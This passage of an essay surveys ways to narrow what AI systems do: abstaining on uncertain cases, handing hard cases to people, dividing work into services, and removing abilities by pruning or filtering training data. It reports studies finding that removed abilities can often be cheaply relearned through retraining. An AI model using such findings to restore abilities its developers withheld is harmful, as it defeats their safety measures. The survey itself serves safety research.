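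Experiments suggest that systems can detect many of their likely mistakes, but less reliably on unfamiliar material. In 2020, Amita Kamath, Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested a question-answering model on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar types of question. When the model used its own confidence to choose which questions to answer, it could answer 48% of them at 80% accuracy. A separate program, trained with some other unfamiliar questions to predict the model's errors, raised this to 56%, which still left 44% of the questions unanswered.

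In five image and text datasets, Erik Jones and colleagues found that letting a model abstain could raise its overall accuracy while also widening the accuracy gap between groups. For some groups, accuracy on the questions it still answered fell as it abstained more. The models they tested are old, and current ones may judge their own answers better, but cases that only look ordinary will still be hard to detect.

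Handing the right cases to people can work very well in tests on past data. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues reported in 2023 that a system for choosing between an AI's reading of a breast scan and the doctors' reading cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers. But the doctors had read those scans without the system, so the study did not test how well they read when they know a machine is passing them the hard cases.

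When an AI passes a case to a person, what the person is told can change how well they perform. Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues gave people wildlife photographs that an AI had declined to judge. People did significantly better when they were told that the AI had deferred but not what it would have answered. A company that shows its clerk the program's rejected guess might therefore get worse answers.

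METEO's translators seem to have coped well after the machine took over the routine sentences. Nearly all the translators stayed for at least two or three years, though Thouin doesn't report how accurate they were. They also had minutes to do their work, which a driverless car's remote assistant may not have.

Giving the machine too much of a task can also cost more than not using it. Machine translation of the aircraft manuals cost 18.3 cents a word, of which revision made up 37%, or about 6.8 cents. The other 11.5 cents went on preparing the text and running the computer, and the government paid this even for sentences the system failed to translate. To match the 14.5 cents a word for human translation, revision would have had to fall to 3 cents, which was unlikely while revisers were translating a third of the text from scratch.

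### Dividing the work among services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a way to get very capable AI without building a single general agent. People would instead use a large collection of services, each of which performs some task. One service would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do almost anything. Agents would be one type of product among many, and people's goals would guide the work.

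Drexler allows services to have broad knowledge. He argues that a translator, one of his main examples, can know a great deal about the world and still do nothing but translate. He also accepts that services would carry serious risks of their own, and that people could use them to build dangerous agents.

Dividing a task works well when engineers can do it once and use the same stages for every input. METEO had separate stages for place names, dates, times and temperatures, and every forecast went through them in the same order. Division can also help with long tasks, because someone can check what each service delivers instead of waiting for the final result, much as checks before quoting helped Anthropic's shop.

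Dividing a task among bounded services leaves an open-ended task for whatever does the dividing if each case needs dividing differently. Suppose a customer writes to a furniture shop: "The cot arrived with a cracked leg and the baby is due on Friday." One service looks up orders, another issues refunds and a third arranges deliveries. A refund or a replacement in ten days would follow the shop's rules, but neither would give the parents a cot by Friday. The component that passes the message to the services has to recognise that the date matters, and perhaps ask whether the damaged cot is safe to repair.

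Joining the results is difficult for similar reasons. The fourteen departments in Simon's battleship example form 91 pairs (14 × 13 / 2), and in any pair, a decision by one department can spoil the other's work. Nobody could list all these conflicts in advance.

Drexler could answer that the program dividing the work may also have broad knowledge without aims of its own, or that people can divide the work themselves. Both are reasonable answers to the fear of a dangerous agent. In either case, though, the work as a whole still needs general reasoning, which the shop has moved to one place. Moving it may still be worthwhile, because a manager can read the instructions passed between services more easily than the workings of a single large model.

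### Removing abilities the task doesn't need

The remaining method changes the system instead of the task. If a company wants an invoice reader that can't also write software, it could train a small model on invoices alone. It could use distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the answers of a large one. Or it could prune a large network by deleting some of its parts, usually followed by more training to recover lost performance.

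Training a translation tool on one subject works for weather. Langlais and colleagues built a translator from past forecasts alone and got results comparable to METEO's. The government's current weather tool was also trained only on earlier bulletins and alerts. The drawback is worse performance on other kinds of text. A witness told Canada's Parliament that a translation tool trained on official documents did much worse on emails, according to openparliament.ca.

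For some other tasks, starting from a general model is more efficient. Michaud and colleagues, whose small networks needed broader training to learn one skill, also tried to make a network that recognised only handwritten even digits. Pruning a general network took less data than distillation or training from scratch, and produced smaller networks at the same accuracy. They got a similar result with language models that predict Python code, though they called it tentative.

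In the Python experiment, after some retraining, deleting parts of the model at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed to matter least for Python. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to cut a model down to a single skill, because choosing carefully should have worked better if the model had kept its Python ability in one place. The experiment also didn't test what else the pruned models could do. The results therefore support pruning as a way to make a model small, but not yet as a way to make it safe by narrowing what it can do.

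Later work has found other skills that are similarly hard to separate. *SCALPEL* (2026) describes attempts to remove 24 language abilities, one at a time, from a model with about a billion parameters. Most could be removed with moderate damage to the model's other abilities. Abilities such as holding a conversation were harder to isolate because they depend on much of what the model uses for everything else it writes. Cruder methods do more damage. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), removing four of the sixteen blocks from a model of similar size reduced five of the six abilities tested to chance.

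Pruning, or removing parts of a model, is easier with some models than others. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) tested models that control household devices. One was made of many sub-networks, called experts, and removing 70% of them caused no significant loss. Ordinary networks had much sharper limits. As researchers removed more, models began to get the exact device or action wrong before they got the person's general intention wrong, and heavily pruned ones tended to refuse requests. Neither result shows which other abilities the pruning removed.

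Developers can also try to keep a model from learning an ability. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on Wikipedia so that articles labelled as biology changed only a reserved set of its parts, then deleted those parts. The method slowed general training by 6%. The model then needed 92 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to relearn the biology, compared with 13 million when a common method was used to make a model forget it after training. Strict filtering of the training data was equally hard to reverse, but it also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

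General learning can replace much of what developers withhold from training. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models on games in which nobody ever gave check. When shown a position with a check, these models still ranked the human player's move first among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for normally trained models. In a related experiment, they kept models from learning how to answer check and taught them later. These models needed less than 1% of the training a new model would have needed, or 3–7.5% including a warm-up period. Models that were better at everything else needed less.

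This is a preprint and its largest models had 7 billion parameters, but its findings fit well with the other evidence of shared skills. Someone who can retrain a capable model may be able to restore a missing ability with little effort. Removal gives better protection against ordinary users, who can only send the model messages. Protection is strongest when the model never learned anything close to the missing skill, as with a program trained only on weather forecasts.

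### Matching methods to tasks

Removing abilities from an invoice reader makes it more likely to only read invoices, but reading them is still as open-ended as before. Each of the other methods reduces some of what makes a task open-ended.

| Method | What it reduces | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting the input, including forms | Open inputs, and some unstated requirements | People whose case doesn't fit get a wrong answer or none |
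| Changing the rules | The need to model other people | Useful exceptions, and someone must be able to impose the rules |
| Handing over hard cases | Errors in rare cases, if the system recognises them | Staff, delay, and some cases that look ordinary |
| Dividing the work | Long horizons, by allowing checks along the way | Someone must divide the work and join the results |
| Removing abilities | What the system can do outside the task | Weaker performance on unfamiliar cases, and retraining may restore the abilities |

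Unstated requirements are the hardest to deal with, because a form or formal specification can include a requirement only after somebody has thought of it.

None of these methods works for a task whose purpose is to handle the unforeseen. Suppose a company has software that restarts its servers after any known fault, and pays an engineer to be on call at night for when that fails. If it restricted her to known faults, she would have nothing to do. No form could list the problems she will meet, and nobody can divide up a repair before knowing what has broken. The company can't say which of her skills are unnecessary either, since last month's fault was a flooded basement. Handing hard cases to a person doesn't help, because she is the person the software already hands them to.
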